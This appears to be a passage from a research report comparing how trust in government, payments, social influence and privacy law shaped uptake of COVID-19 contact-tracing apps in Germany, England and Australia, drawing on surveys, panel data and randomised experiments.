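The German government and the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), the national public health agency, launched the Corona-Warn-App on 16 June 2020. SAP and Deutsche Telekom built it, according to Hertie School's *How effective is Germany’s COVID-19 contact tracing app*. The app was voluntary, kept records of encounters on the phone and did not track location. Users could switch off the warnings or delete the app at any time. People had downloaded it 22.4 million times by 12 November 2020, equal to 27% of the population if each download was by a different person.

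More Germans were unwilling to use the app than unable to install it. Blom and colleagues estimated that 81% of people aged 18 to 77 had a suitable phone and could install the app, alone or with help, but only 35% were also willing to install it and follow its advice. The other 46% were able but unwilling, while 19% of the age group lacked a suitable phone or couldn't install the app. By 10 July, 36% said they had installed it.

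Willingness was low among the people who could have spread the virus most. Among those who had socialised several times in the past week and worked full time outside the home, 91% were able to use the app, but only 31% were also willing. Blom and colleagues found that only 13% of the unwilling people in this group were very concerned about their privacy and only 10% felt personally threatened by the virus. However, 65% thought that government measures against the pandemic did more economic damage than good, an objection that better data protection would not have addressed.

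### Uptake recorded on people's phones

Download totals do not show who the users are, and the app's privacy design prevented the government from finding out. Munzert, Selb and colleagues (2021) got round this in *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* by surveying 2,044 members of a commercial online panel. For 649 of them, the researchers also had records from tracking software the members had agreed to have on their phones.

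*Tracking a tracing app*, the team's own account of the project, explains that the software was already running when the survey began, about six weeks after the app's launch. The team could therefore look back to the app's first day. It could also time each session to the second for more than a hundred days, even for people who dropped out of the survey. The software initially failed to record app use on iPhones, and the team could not recover that data, so it later collected another round from all types of phone. Session records also show only that someone opened the app, although tracing runs in the background.

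Uptake was far higher among people who trusted the government than among those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 27 to 44 percentage points. The gap is similar to the 32 points in the Swiss survey by von Wyl and colleagues, which relied entirely on self-reports. The phone records make it less likely that false claims of use explain the gap.

The gap in uptake between people with more and less trust in the government does not measure the effect of trust, because trust was not randomly assigned. The survey also took place after the app's launch, so a good experience with the app could have raised trust. Munzert and colleagues also found higher uptake among people at greater risk of severe illness and people who followed precautions such as wearing a mask.

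Differences in caution alone could produce such a gap. Suppose that 60% of cautious people and 10% of everyone else install the app, whatever they think of the government. If 80% of trusting people are cautious but only 20% of distrustful people are, uptake will be 50% in the trusting group and 20% in the distrustful one. That 30-point gap is within the German interval, even though trust has no effect in this example.

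### Two-minute videos and offers of up to 5 euros

Random assignment deals with this problem, because cautious and trusting people are equally likely to end up in any group. Munzert and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on their panel. In one, they showed people two-minute videos about how the app worked, its privacy protections and its benefits. In the other, they offered people 1, 2 or 5 euros to use the app.

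The videos raised knowledge of the app by 0.25 standard deviations and improved attitudes towards it by 0.11. If scores follow a bell curve, the average viewer knew more than about 60% of people who had not seen a video, and had a better opinion of the app than about 54% of them. The videos did not measurably raise tracked uptake.

Payment offers increased tracked uptake by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 22). Munzert told the Hertie School that payments could help "when information and arguments have reached their limits". The school also reported that the effect was particularly strong among young people.

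The size of the effect suggests that many non-users had no strong objection. Five euros might persuade someone who thinks the app is probably pointless or has never got round to installing it, but is unlikely to change the mind of someone who expects the state to use it for surveillance. This fits with the French students who said they had not had time to think about StopCovid, and the hospital visitors in Singapore who were willing to use TraceTogether long before they did.

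However, the tracked participants had already let a market research company record what they did on their phones, so probably few of them were very anxious about privacy. As panel members, they were also used to doing small tasks for small rewards. A national offer of 5 euros might work less well on people who have never joined a panel, particularly those who most distrust data collection.

### Students paid to keep the app running

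*Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* (Fast and Schnurr, 2025) reports an experiment at the University of Passau in Bavaria on what happens after people have been paid. Between 15 July and 3 August 2020, 367 students took part in online sessions. The invitations did not mention contact tracing, so students could not sign up or stay away because of the topic.

Each session had one of four offers, assigned at random. Fast and Schnurr (2020), in *Incentivizing Data Donations*, the plan registered before the experiment, set out the procedure:

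1. The researchers presented the app's purpose, its technology and the data it collected. They did this in every session, including those without payment.
2. Students decided whether to install the app.
3. Those who said yes had to show the running app to the researchers.
4. Two weeks later, they had to prove that tracing was still on.

The researchers checked again in an unannounced follow-up in March 2021, eight months after the sessions. They counted students as active if tracing had been switched on for at least 12 of the previous 14 days. The payment was 10 euros, about the hourly minimum wage, on top of fees for taking part.

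The plan was to have 90 students per group, but 169 of the 367 already had the app and another 25 had unsuitable phones, so the main analysis covers the remaining 173. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the reported differences between groups and may be a few points off.

| Offer | Students | Installed the app | Active after 14 days | Active after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
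| No payment | 52 | about 29% | 19% | 17% |
| 10 euros at once for installing | 35 | about 94% | about 40% | 20% |
| 10 euros after 14 days if tracing stayed on | 38 | about 74% | 58% | 29% |
| 10 euros at once, to keep or give to charity | 48 | about 84% | about 31% | about 23% |

After 14 days, the share of active users was three times as high with the delayed bonus as with no payment. Immediate payment got almost every student to install the app, but more than half of them had stopped running it within two weeks. Fewer students installed the app for the delayed bonus, but more of them kept it running because they had to leave tracing on to earn the money. The difference between the two payment schemes after 14 days was not statistically significant.

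After eight months, Fast and Schnurr found no significant differences between the groups. Nearly four in five of the students who had installed the app for immediate payment had stopped using it, compared with two in five of the unpaid installers. The most common reasons students gave for stopping were having to keep Bluetooth on (24 students) and the app's lack of benefit (20). Many students switched the app off or deleted it, even though they didn't have to do anything to keep it running.

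The researchers conclude that one-off payments do not sustain use. This is convincing for immediate payment, which ended only 3 points above no payment, but less certain for the bonus, which ended 12 points above it (29% against 17%). With 38 students in one group and 52 in the other, the margin of error on that 12-point difference is about 18 points either way, so the bonus may have had no lasting effect or quite a large one. About a fifth of the 173 students also missed each follow-up, which adds to the uncertainty.

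By a rough calculation, the bonus costs a government more per extra user as its effect fades. Offering it to 100 students would cost about 580 euros, since 58 would earn it, and would produce 39 more active users after two weeks than offering nothing. That is about 15 euros for each extra user. If the 12-point difference at eight months is real, each extra user still active by then costs nearly 50 euros. For immediate payment, the cost is more than 300 euros. Fast and Schnurr recommend repeated payments that depend on continued use, but they did not test them.

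#### Why the money did not put people off

Economists have long worried that payment can discourage good deeds, because a person who gives blood for money can no longer feel generous about it. The charity option tested this. If payment had put students off in this way, letting them donate the money should have brought in more of them. It did not, and only 12% of the students in that group chose the charity.

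Payment did change who joined. Unpaid installers rated their own altruism at 5.90 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.95 for those who joined for the bonus. Fast and Schnurr think this explains why paid users were quicker to leave. People who care less about helping others have little reason to accept shorter battery life once they have the money.

#### What the unpaid students add

The unpaid group is also a small test of persuasion. After a presentation and a direct request, about 29% installed the app, and 17% of the group were still running it eight months later. That is close to the result for immediate payment. But every group saw a presentation, so the effect of the talk is unknown.

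Comparing the paid and unpaid groups is also not quite fair, because only 32% of all the students in the unpaid sessions already had the app, compared with 44–57% in the paid sessions. The unpaid group therefore probably still included more people who were easy to win over, so payment may have had a somewhat larger effect than it appears.

Fast and Schnurr did not ask about trust in the government. They found no relationship between general worries about online privacy and installing the app, but students who considered the app's data more sensitive were less likely to install it. Each step up the sensitivity scale went with a drop of about 6 percentage points in the likelihood of installing it, and the relationship still held after eight months.

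A separate group of 94 students went through the same procedure but only had to say whether they would install the app. Excluding students who already had it, the share who said yes was 2.3 times the share of unpaid students who actually installed it. This is strong evidence of a gap between intention and behaviour, because the two groups came from the same student pool and faced the same question at almost the same time. Surveys that measure only intentions could easily make persuasion look far more effective than it is.

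### Trust in the app and belief that it works

Surveys can still show what non-users were thinking. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,357 people in Germany in four rounds between March and November 2020 for *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*. Each round had a different sample, so they could compare public opinion over time but not follow individuals.

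In the two survey rounds after the launch, 36% and then 41% said they had downloaded the app. People who trusted its security were more likely to have downloaded it, as were people who believed it was effective. Trust in security meant believing that the app protected privacy, collected only necessary data, used that data only for the pandemic and kept it safe from outsiders. This is trust in the app and its operators rather than in the government as a whole.

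Among people who had not downloaded the app, the strongest predictor of whether they intended to was belief in its effectiveness, meaning that it would slow the virus, reduce their own risk and help them return to normal activities. Trust in the app's security was a weaker predictor of these intentions than of past downloads.

Trust may get people to join early, while doubts about usefulness hold back the rest. Alternatively, users may have come to trust the app because nothing bad happened after they installed it, which would strengthen the link between trust and past downloads but leave future intentions unaffected. People with a lot of trust may also have joined already, so the remaining non-users would differ less in trust than the whole population does. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and as the students' behaviour showed, intentions are a poor guide to what people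 do.

About half of non-users rated the app's security higher than its risk of harm, compared with more than 80% of users. Their main reasons for not downloading it were doubts about its effectiveness and worries about privacy. Many also misunderstood how it worked. Only 35% of non-users in late summer and 26% in November knew that it used Bluetooth, compared with 76% and 65% of users. The video experiment showed that information can correct this misunderstanding, but better knowledge did not noticeably increase use.

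### Feeling close to the government, or to friends

Trust may depend on whether people feel the government is on their side. Psychologists call this identification, the sense that a group is part of who you are. Scholl and Sassenberg (2021), in *How Identification With the Social Environment and With the Government*, tested whether people who identified with members of the government, or with the people around them, were more likely to accept the app.

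The researchers surveyed 355 people just before the launch, 308 on launch day and 381 in November 2020. People who identified more with the government trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to use the app. They recruited through a university email list, and most respondents were women in their early twenties, so the results may not apply to older people.

Trust in the government was more weakly linked to installing the app than to intending to use it. On launch day, trust had a correlation of 0.46 with intentions and 0.23 with having installed a tracing app. In November, its correlation with having the official app was 0.30. Some of the gap arises because a yes-or-no answer usually gives a lower correlation than a seven-point scale, and because many people had had only a few hours to install the app on launch day. Even so, a correlation of 0.30 means trust accounts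 for only about 9% of the variation in who had installed it.

How strongly respondents identified with the people nearby had almost no direct correlation with whether they installed the app (−0.02 on launch day and 0.08 in November). Scholl and Sassenberg found a small indirect link in November, through trust in the government. Nearly all respondents felt very close to their social circle, with averages above 6 out of 7, so their answers varied too little to make an effect easy to detect.

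Scholl and Sassenberg suggest that politicians could raise uptake by encouraging a sense of "us". They tried to test something similar by making some respondents more aware of their ties to the government or to the people around them. This did not change how strongly respondents identified with either, so the published results are correlations. The failure is another sign that a brief message is a weak way to change people's relationship with their government.

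#### Virologists, relatives and politicians

Sadeghi, Pape and Harborth (2023), in *The Impact of Individuals’ Social Environments on Contact Tracing App Use*, asked people more directly whose views influenced them. They chose a sample of 833 people, about half of whom used the app, and surveyed them in January 2021 and again in October and November. Each person rated on a seven-point scale how strongly various groups influenced them for or against using it.

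With the other groups' influence held constant, each extra point of influence for virologists and the RKI raised the odds of using the app by 44%. Each point for friends and family raised them by 36%. Friends' views mattered in England too. Each point for politicians lowered the odds by about 10%. The estimates for the media, family doctors and social media were too uncertain to show an effect.

The result for politicians is weak evidence that they put anybody off the app. Users reported more encouragement from politicians than non-users did, at 5.0 points compared with 4.2. The negative effect appears only after adjusting for the other groups, and it is barely significant. Politicians and virologists were both recommending the app, so the analysis has to separate two influences that many people probably experienced together.

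The RKI result bears more directly on the official claim about trust. The RKI is a federal agency that helped launch the app, so the most influential group in the study included part of the government. Sadeghi and colleagues asked about virologists and the RKI in the same question, which means we can't tell how much of the effect came from the RKI. But the contrast with politicians fits the British case, where many people may have judged the app by the NHS rather than by ministers.

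These findings are correlational, as Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge. People who use an app may remember more encouragement to use it, or choose friends who think as they do. Opinions also changed more than behaviour. Both users and non-users thought politicians had become less favourable to the app between the two rounds, and friends and family more favourable, but the number of users among the 833 rose only from 409 to 427.

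### Is a two-minute video a fair test of building trust?

People form their trust in a government over years of dealing with officials and watching politicians, so two minutes of video explaining an app and the government's case for it could hardly change that trust much. The videos did not change what people did, and the payments worked better, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the official claim.

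If trust caused the entire gap of 27 to 44 points, and the trusting and distrustful groups were about two standard deviations apart, then raising trust by one standard deviation would raise uptake by roughly 14 to 22 points. The videos improved attitudes by only 0.11 standard deviations. If trust rose by the same amount, uptake should have risen by about 2 points.

The experiment was probably too small to detect such an effect. The estimate for payment has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and a similarly precise estimate for the videos could not distinguish a 2-point effect from zero. The experiment would therefore probably have found no measurable effect whether trust had no influence on uptake or as much as the officials believe.

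The timing of the videos also reduced their effect. Fast and Schnurr cite a survey in which 85% of Germans had already heard of the app, half thought it would change nothing and only a fifth believed it could help public life return to normal. Many of the people most open to persuasion had installed it within weeks of the launch. A video shown before the launch, when fewer people had made up their minds, might have worked better.

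The videos are a much fairer test of the information campaigns that governments often run to build trust. These campaigns also consist largely of short messages about how a system works and why it is safe. Munzert and colleagues showed that such messages can teach people about an app without getting many more of them to use it.

The payments do not show whether trust matters either. The extra users may all have been people who trusted the government enough to use the app but had not bothered to install it. If so, distrust would still limit how many people a payment could reach, and the same payment would add fewer users in a country with less trust than Germany. To test this, researchers would need to compare the effect of the same offer on trusting and distrustful people.

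To test the official claim more closely, researchers could randomly vary something that gives people a reason to trust, such as which body runs the app, what the law allows it to do with the data, or whether an independent auditor checks it. They could then record use on people's phones for several months. The German experiments had phone records and a long follow-up, but they varied only what people were told and what they were paid.

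## England, where friends' views and privacy worries mattered first

Most surveys of contact-tracing apps questioned people once. In England, political scientists questioned the same people before the app's launch, soon after it and again four months later, so they could distinguish early users from people who started late or stopped using the app. Friends' views and privacy worries were linked to early use, and doubts about the evidence were linked to stopping. Trust in the government was linked only to starting late.

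### An app with the health service's name

The UK government tested an app with a central server on the Isle of Wight in May and June 2020, then withdrew it. Its replacement, the NHS COVID-19 app, used the Google and Apple framework and launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Besides receiving alerts about contacts, users could look up the local risk level, check symptoms, book a test and check in at venues. An alert advised them to isolate for up to ten days. They had no legal duty to follow that advice, but they did have to isolate if a human contact tracer told them to.

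Estimates of uptake depend on who was counted. The table draws on *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology* (Horvath, Banducci and colleagues, 2022), *One year of digital contact tracing* (Al-Haboubi, Exley and colleagues, 2023), *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), and *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023).

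| Source | Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Adults in England who said they used the app | November 2020 | 41% |
| Al-Haboubi and colleagues | Smartphone users aged 18–79 in England and Wales who said they had it installed | November 2020 | 52% |
| Dowthwaite and colleagues | UK residents aged 16–75 who said they had downloaded and kept it | December 2020 | 49% |
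| Kendall and colleagues | Phones with the app that went online that day, as a share of people over 16 in England and Wales | Late December 2020 | 29% |

The surveys give much higher figures than the phone records, as in Switzerland and probably for the same reasons. Even the survey figures were lower than the 60.3% who said they were willing to use an app in *Belief of having had unconfirmed Covid-19 infection reduces willingness to participate*, a pre-launch survey of 12,434 people across the UK.

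### Who joined, who left and who joined late

Horvath and colleagues surveyed 5,000 people in July 2020, 3,700 of them again in November, and the remaining 2,500 in March 2021. All the results come from those 2,500, who matched the population of England in age, gender and region.

In November, 41% of them said they used the app. By March, 12% of those users (124 people) had stopped and 7% of the non-users (98 people) had started. Uptake fell only from 41% to 40%, so two separate surveys would not have shown that 222 people had switched.

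Attitudes predicted early use better than age, education or local infection rates did. People were more likely to use the app if their friends, family and colleagues thought it a good idea, and less likely if they worried about privacy. For the attitudes with the strongest effects, a difference of one standard deviation roughly doubled or halved the odds of using the app (about 0.7 in log odds). Doubling the odds would raise a 41% chance of using it to 58%.

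General trust in the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, made little difference to early use. The belief that the app would slow the virus also made little difference, unlike in Germany. Some people had no real choice, since 36% of non-users, about a fifth of the whole sample, said they lacked a suitable phone, though a few of them may have been wrong.

Between November and March, people who trusted the government more were more likely to start using the app. Horvath and colleagues suggest that trust mattered more in this period because of the severe winter wave and the early success of the vaccination programme. They call trust "key" to adoption at this stage, but there was only about one late joiner for every ten early users.

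Among people who already had the app, those who had wanted more transparent evidence that it worked were more likely to have stopped using it by March. Those who thought it useful were somewhat more likely to have kept it.

A survey of 1,001 people in December 2020 by Dowthwaite and colleagues found a similar difference between people who refused the app and people who deleted it. Of the 264 who did not intend to download it, 39.8% did not want to be tracked and 30.3% thought it would not be effective. The 81 who had deleted it more often doubted its effectiveness (34.6%) than objected to tracking (27.2%). Distrust of the people who built the app was a reason for 27.3% of those who refused it and 17.3% of those who deleted it.

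### What following the same people adds

People in the English panel gave their views on the evidence in November, and some of them later stopped using the app. Because they expressed their doubts beforehand, they are less likely to have invented them to justify stopping. A single survey could not show which came first.

The panel is less helpful about early use because Horvath and colleagues asked about friends' views, privacy and the app in the same November questionnaire, when early users already had the app. Using it may have affected what people said about their friends' views, as it may have in the German surveys on social circles.

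The findings on trust have a similar problem. Horvath and colleagues related use in November to trust in November, and continued use in March to trust in March. If they treated late joiners the same way, a good experience of the app or the vaccination programme could have raised trust after people joined. But they also asked about trust in July, two months before the launch, and have made the data public. Comparing the July answers with later use would come close to the missing test of whether trust before a launch predicts use after it.

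Trust may also affect uptake partly by reducing privacy worries. *COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, a British interview study, found that people who worried about surveillance often also doubted that the government would handle their data responsibly. Horvath and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the effect of trust by adjusting for privacy worries, as can happen when studies adjust for perceived efficacy.

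This may help explain why Al-Haboubi and colleagues found a much stronger link. Their panel answered seven questionnaires between October 2020 and September 2021. After adjustment for education, region, health and other differences, the odds of having the app were 62% lower among people with less trust in information from the government. The question about information was narrower than the one about general trust in the government, and closer to what an app user relies on. Whether people believe official information about an app may affect uptake even if their opinion of ministers doesn't.

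The English panel also included few people who left the app or joined late, and non-users skipped more of the questions about the app. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Leaving out the incomplete answers, rather than estimating them, hardly changed the results for joining but changed which attitudes were significantly linked to staying. The findings about who left are therefore less certain than those about who joined first.

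*Ecologies of Public Trust* (Samuel, Lucivero and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 15 Isle of Wight residents during the trial of the first app, which 13 of them had downloaded. One resident thought the government incompetent but was afraid of the virus and installed the app anyway, then removed it after reading about its faults online and talking to other people. Another distrusted the government, was not much afraid of the virus and never installed it. Fifteen volunteers recruited mostly online cannot represent the country, but the first case shows that people who distrust the government may still use the app, and that other people's opinions can lead them to give it up.

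### Trust in the NHS and trust in the government

*Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James, 2020) describes the May 2020 experiment mentioned earlier, which measured how much Britons preferred an app run by the NHS to one run by the government. Each of the 1,504 participants saw five pairs of imaginary apps and chose the one in each pair that they would be more likely to install.

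Participants picked an app with a central NHS server in 55.9% of the comparisons in which it appeared, an app that stored data on the phone in 47.6%, and one with a central government server in 45.9%. Moving the central server from the government to the NHS raised this share by about 10 points, more than storing data on the phone did. Even people who were satisfied with the government's handling of the pandemic mostly preferred the NHS. A warning about data breaches, shown to a random subset of participants, made no significant difference.

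The experiment had no "neither" option, so it measured which app people preferred, not how many would install one. It also described each design clearly, but many people misunderstood the real app. In the later panel, non-users were far more likely than users to think the police or their broadband provider would see the data, and about 40% of users wrongly believed the app recorded their exact location.

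After the launch, Dowthwaite and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in the bodies involved in contact tracing from 1 to 5. *The relationship between trust and attitudes towards the COVID-19 digital contact-tracing app* (Dowthwaite, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) compared these ratings with a combined score for trust in the app.

| Body | Average trust | Correlation with trust in the app |
|---|---|---|
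| NHS | 4.11 | 0.47 |
| Local council | 3.30 | 0.51 |
| Big technology companies | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| UK Government | 3.01 | 0.53 |
| Private contractors, such as Serco | 2.83 | 0.49 |

People trusted the NHS far more than the government, but their trust in the app was related at least as closely to their trust in the government as to their trust in the NHS. If nearly everyone trusts the NHS, its name may make the app more acceptable to nearly everyone, and the remaining differences between people will depend on something else, such as their opinion of ministers. The NHS could then partly explain Britain's high uptake despite low trust in its government, as the comparison of European countries suggested, even if the government's reputation also mattered.

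These correlations are similar in size, and they describe trust in the app rather than use of it. Trust averaged 3.89 among people who had the app and 2.78 among those who did not intend to download it, but users had been able to get used to it for up to three months.

Dowthwaite and colleagues found lower trust in the NHS among ethnic minority respondents, 13.9% of whom had deleted the app, compared with 7.4% of white respondents. According to LSHTM's *Use it or lose it*, Al-Haboubi and colleagues found that ethnic minorities, particularly people of Pakistani origin, were less likely to install the app, and suggested lower trust in the government as one reason. They did not test that explanation directly.

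### Checking in at the pub

The app's most practical function, which had little to do with Bluetooth, let visitors check in to pubs, restaurants and other venues by scanning a QR code. When the app launched, the law in England required venues to take visitors' contact details, on paper or by QR code. In Wales this was only a recommendation (Exley, Boadu and colleagues, 2026, *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*). Most of these venues were closed for much of the winter.

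As restrictions eased in spring 2021, people entering some venues had to give their details. Kendall and colleagues report that check-ins then rose rapidly and that the rule appeared to increase uptake. Active users rose from about 13.5 million in December 2020 to 18 million in early July 2021, or from 29% to 38% of people over 16.

This rule was weaker than Singapore's because anyone could fill in a form instead, so the app was a convenience, much like the French app for the health pass. People also had more reason to want warnings in June and July, when the Delta variant was spreading. But the reasons people gave for installing the app suggest that the venue rule played a part. In the panel followed by Al-Haboubi and colleagues, the most common reason for installing it at launch was civic responsibility (58.7%). Among people who first installed it from November 2020 onwards, the most common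 reason was needing to scan the code at a venue (35.3%).

Those later installers were also less comfortable storing data in the app. Only 16.3% were completely comfortable, compared with 33.5% of people who installed it at launch. Dowthwaite and colleagues found that trust in the app had almost no relationship with downloading it to check in (a correlation of 0.17), but a stronger one with downloading it to help the NHS (0.43). Some people seem to have installed the app for a practical reason when an appeal to public spirit would not have persuaded them.

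Many of the new users also had contact tracing switched on. Kendall and colleagues estimate that between 71% and 88% of active users did, with the share generally falling over the year. Even at 88%, at most about 11.9 million phones were tracing in December, compared with 13.9 million at the late-June peak. The venue rule and the summer wave together added at least 2 million phones to the tracing network.

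### The pingdemic

Alerts rose with infections in the summer of 2021. The app told more than 600,000 people to isolate in a single week in July, or about one for every 23 phones running tracing at its peak. Employers ran short of staff, and newspapers called it the "pingdemic". The alerts mainly reflected how many people had the virus, but much of the coverage treated them as a fault in the app.

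The government responded by making the app less sensitive. When a user without symptoms tested positive, the app now looked for contacts over the previous two days instead of five, according to Healthcare IT News' *Public adoption survey shows more than a third deleted COVID-19 contact tracing*. From 16 August, officials advised most fully vaccinated contacts to take a test instead of isolating.

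That article's headline is wrong about deletions. It refers to the December 2020 survey by Dowthwaite and colleagues, in which 35.8% of people who had heard of the app either had deleted it or did not intend to download it. Only 8.4% had deleted it, about one in seven of those who had ever downloaded it, and they did so more than six months before the pingdemic.

Nobody seems to have published a count of deletions that summer, but the number of active users fell 19%, from 18 million in early July to 14.6 million on 24 September. The number of phones running tracing fell 24%, from 13.9 million to 10.6 million, so some people who kept the app probably switched tracing off.

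Fear of being told to isolate is a plausible cause of the app's loss of users. Among people who had not installed the app, the share giving this reason rose from 6.5% in October 2020 to 12.9% in September 2021. But the requirement to check in at venues ended in July 2021, which removed many people's reason for keeping the app. It still had more users in September than in December 2020, so the people who left may have been largely those who had installed it to check in.

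Public support had fallen sharply much earlier. Exley and colleagues added more interviews to the panel used by Al-Haboubi and colleagues and found that 56% of respondents supported the app in October 2020, 40% in November and 32% in early July 2021. By December 2021 support was 29%. Throughout the first year, though, about half of the panel had the app installed. Many people evidently kept an app they no longer supported, perhaps because deleting it took some effort.

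Exley and colleagues think distrust of the government's handling of the pandemic may explain the decline, and people with little trust in it were much less likely to support the app. But they note that trust went up and down over the period, while support mostly fell. Other possible reasons include early faults, such as "ghost" alerts that vanished when users tapped them, and months of lockdown, when people had few contacts for the app to record.

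### Did the app work?

Whether people were right to doubt the app depends on how many infections it prevented. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated this for the app's first three months using two methods. A model based on the number of alerts suggested that the app had reduced cases by 13% (range 5–19%). A comparison of areas with different uptake gave a higher estimate of 24% (14–33%), possibly because it captured other benefits of the app, or because areas with more users differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

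A change to the app strengthens the case that it caused the reduction. On 29 October 2020 its operators lowered the threshold for a risky contact. Alerts per reported case rose 2.9-fold, and the app's estimated effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. If the app had merely been more popular in places that already had fewer infections, changing the threshold should have made little difference.

For the full year to 24 September 2021, Kendall and colleagues could no longer compare areas, because people were travelling more and vaccination had changed the picture. They multiplied five quantities instead:

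1. the number of alerts;
2. the share of alerted people who were infected;
3. how much of a person's infectious period remained before they would have found out some other way;
4. how far an alert reduced their risky contacts;
5. the number of later infections that would have followed from each one prevented.

The app prevented an estimated 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). It sent about 7 million alerts in the year, so it prevented roughly one case for every seven alerts and one death for every 730.

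The least certain input is how people behaved after an alert. The researchers assumed that people cut risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant and 40% afterwards, with wide ranges because there was little data on compliance. Some of the researchers also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app. Their method was otherwise cautious. For example, it counted no benefit from the app once someone had developed symptoms.

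The app could have an effect of this size even though fewer than three in ten people were active users and it could cover only about 8% of encounters under random mixing. Each infection prevented also prevents those that would have followed it, so the effect builds up over a wave. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of Twitter posts, quotes the estimate by Wymant and colleagues that each extra 1% of uptake reduced infections by 0.8–2.3%. In practice, as in the models, an app could therefore help at well below 60% uptake.

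People had better reason to doubt that an alert was worth obeying. In the last three months of 2020, only 5–7% of people who received one went on to report a positive test. The share actually infected was higher, since many never took a test or reported the result, but most of those who stayed at home were probably not infected. Isolating also came to save fewer lives. Kendall and colleagues put the death rate among recorded cases at 1.9% for the Alpha variant and 0.2% for Delta, so preventing a case during the pingdemic saved far fewer lives than preventing one the previous winter, though isolating was just as much of a burden.

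In November 2020, users could not yet have seen good evidence that the app worked, because the first national evaluation covered the period up to the end of December. Researchers had found that the epidemic on the Isle of Wight improved markedly during the trial there, but they could not separate the app's effect from that of the testing and human tracing introduced with it. People who gave up the app that winter because nobody had shown that it worked were right that the evidence was lacking, although the app was preventing infections at the time.

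## Australia, where high trust met an app that found few contacts

When Australia launched its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020, most people approved of how the government was handling the pandemic. Parliament soon passed a strict law to protect the app's data, and officials kept to it. Millions of people registered within weeks. But the app often failed to record encounters, and in New South Wales, the most populous state, it found only 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed.

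### High approval and a strict privacy law

In late April 2020, 84% of Australians thought their government was doing a good job of containing the virus, the second-highest share among the 13 countries in Ipsos' *View of government's job to contain COVID-19 falls in hard hit countries*. In the Lowy Institute's *Response of authorities to Covid-19* (2020), 82% of Australians were confident in the federal government's response, 86% in their state or territory government's and 91% in that of the chief medical officers.

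People can approve of how a government handles a pandemic and still not trust it with their data. In the Essential Report's *Attitudes towards the tracing app* (2020), published in mid-May, only 45% of respondents were confident the government would protect the data COVIDSafe collected, and 31% were not.

The privacy law, passed on 14 May, addressed this doubt. It made it a crime to use the data for anything except contact tracing or to hold it outside Australia, according to Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), which the health department commissioned. The law also barred anyone from forcing people to install the app or discriminating against those who refused, and it required the government to delete the data once the app was no longer needed. COVIDSafe used the same Bluetooth protocol as Singapore's TraceTogether, but Australia restricted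 access to the data at the start, whereas Singapore did so only after admitting that the police could obtain it.

### From 70% willing to about a quarter signed up

Psychologists at the University of Melbourne surveyed Australians twice before the launch and twice after. Their results in the table come from Dennis, *70% of people surveyed said they’d download a coronavirus app*, and Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*. The other figures come from The Conversation's *Labor gains in Newspoll despite Morrison’s continued approval surge*; Thomas, Michaleff and colleagues (2020), *Concerns and Misconceptions About the Australian Government’s COVIDSafe App*; and Chan (2020), *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps Reach 9% Adoption In Most Populous Countries*.

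| Source | Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis | Said they would download a hypothetical government app | Before the launch | 70% |
| The Conversation | Told Newspoll they were prepared to install the government's app | April 2020 | 54% |
| Garrett and colleagues | Said they had downloaded COVIDSafe | 7 May and 23 June 2020 | 44% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Said they had downloaded COVIDSafe | 8–11 May 2020 | 37% |
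| Chan | Estimated installations, as a share of people aged 14 and over | July 2020 | 21.6% |

The size of the intention-behaviour gap depends on which survey question is used to measure intention. The 70% came from people who had just read that containing the virus would save many lives and that an app could help. Newspoll asked about the government's app, and its figure for intention was only 10 points above the share who later said they had the app.

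People's intentions to download the app also seem to have faded quickly. On 7 May, another 17% of respondents said they planned to download it, but the share who had it was no higher in late June. In the late June survey, 86% of users said they had downloaded it within a week of the launch.

Chan's estimate is lower than the official count of 6.5 million downloads by 7 July, which would be about 31% of people aged 14 and over. The official total may include people who installed the app more than once. Both figures are lower than the survey results, as in Switzerland and England. Australia still had the highest uptake of the 13 large countries that Chan compared, but only about half the downloads the government wanted. By October 2020 there were 7.1 million registrations, or 28% of the population, slightly above the average for the 21 voluntary European apps.

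Few people gave distrust of the government as their reason for not downloading the app. Thomas and colleagues asked the 660 people who had refused or were undecided to explain why in their own words, and counted only the first reason each gave. A quarter mentioned privacy, 24% mentioned technical problems such as an old phone, and 17% thought the app was unnecessary. Only 73 people, about one in 20 of the whole sample of 1,500, mentioned distrust of the government. Some of the privacy worries may also have reflected distrust.

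The law and the app's design seem to have reassured people. Garrett and colleagues found that respondents saw COVIDSafe as less risky than the hypothetical tracking systems in the earlier surveys, and its data as less sensitive. But they also thought it the least beneficial, and fewer downloaded it than had said they would use the hypothetical app. Different people answered the earlier and later surveys, and infections had fallen in between, so factors other than privacy and usefulness could also have affected the results.

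### An app that iPhones could not run properly

Apple's software stops apps from running Bluetooth constantly in the background if they later send the data off the phone. This restriction applied to COVIDSafe because infected users uploaded their encounters to a government server. Apps that used the Google and Apple framework avoided it. Until an update on 19 June 2020, COVIDSafe worked well on an iPhone only if the phone was unlocked and the app was open on the screen.

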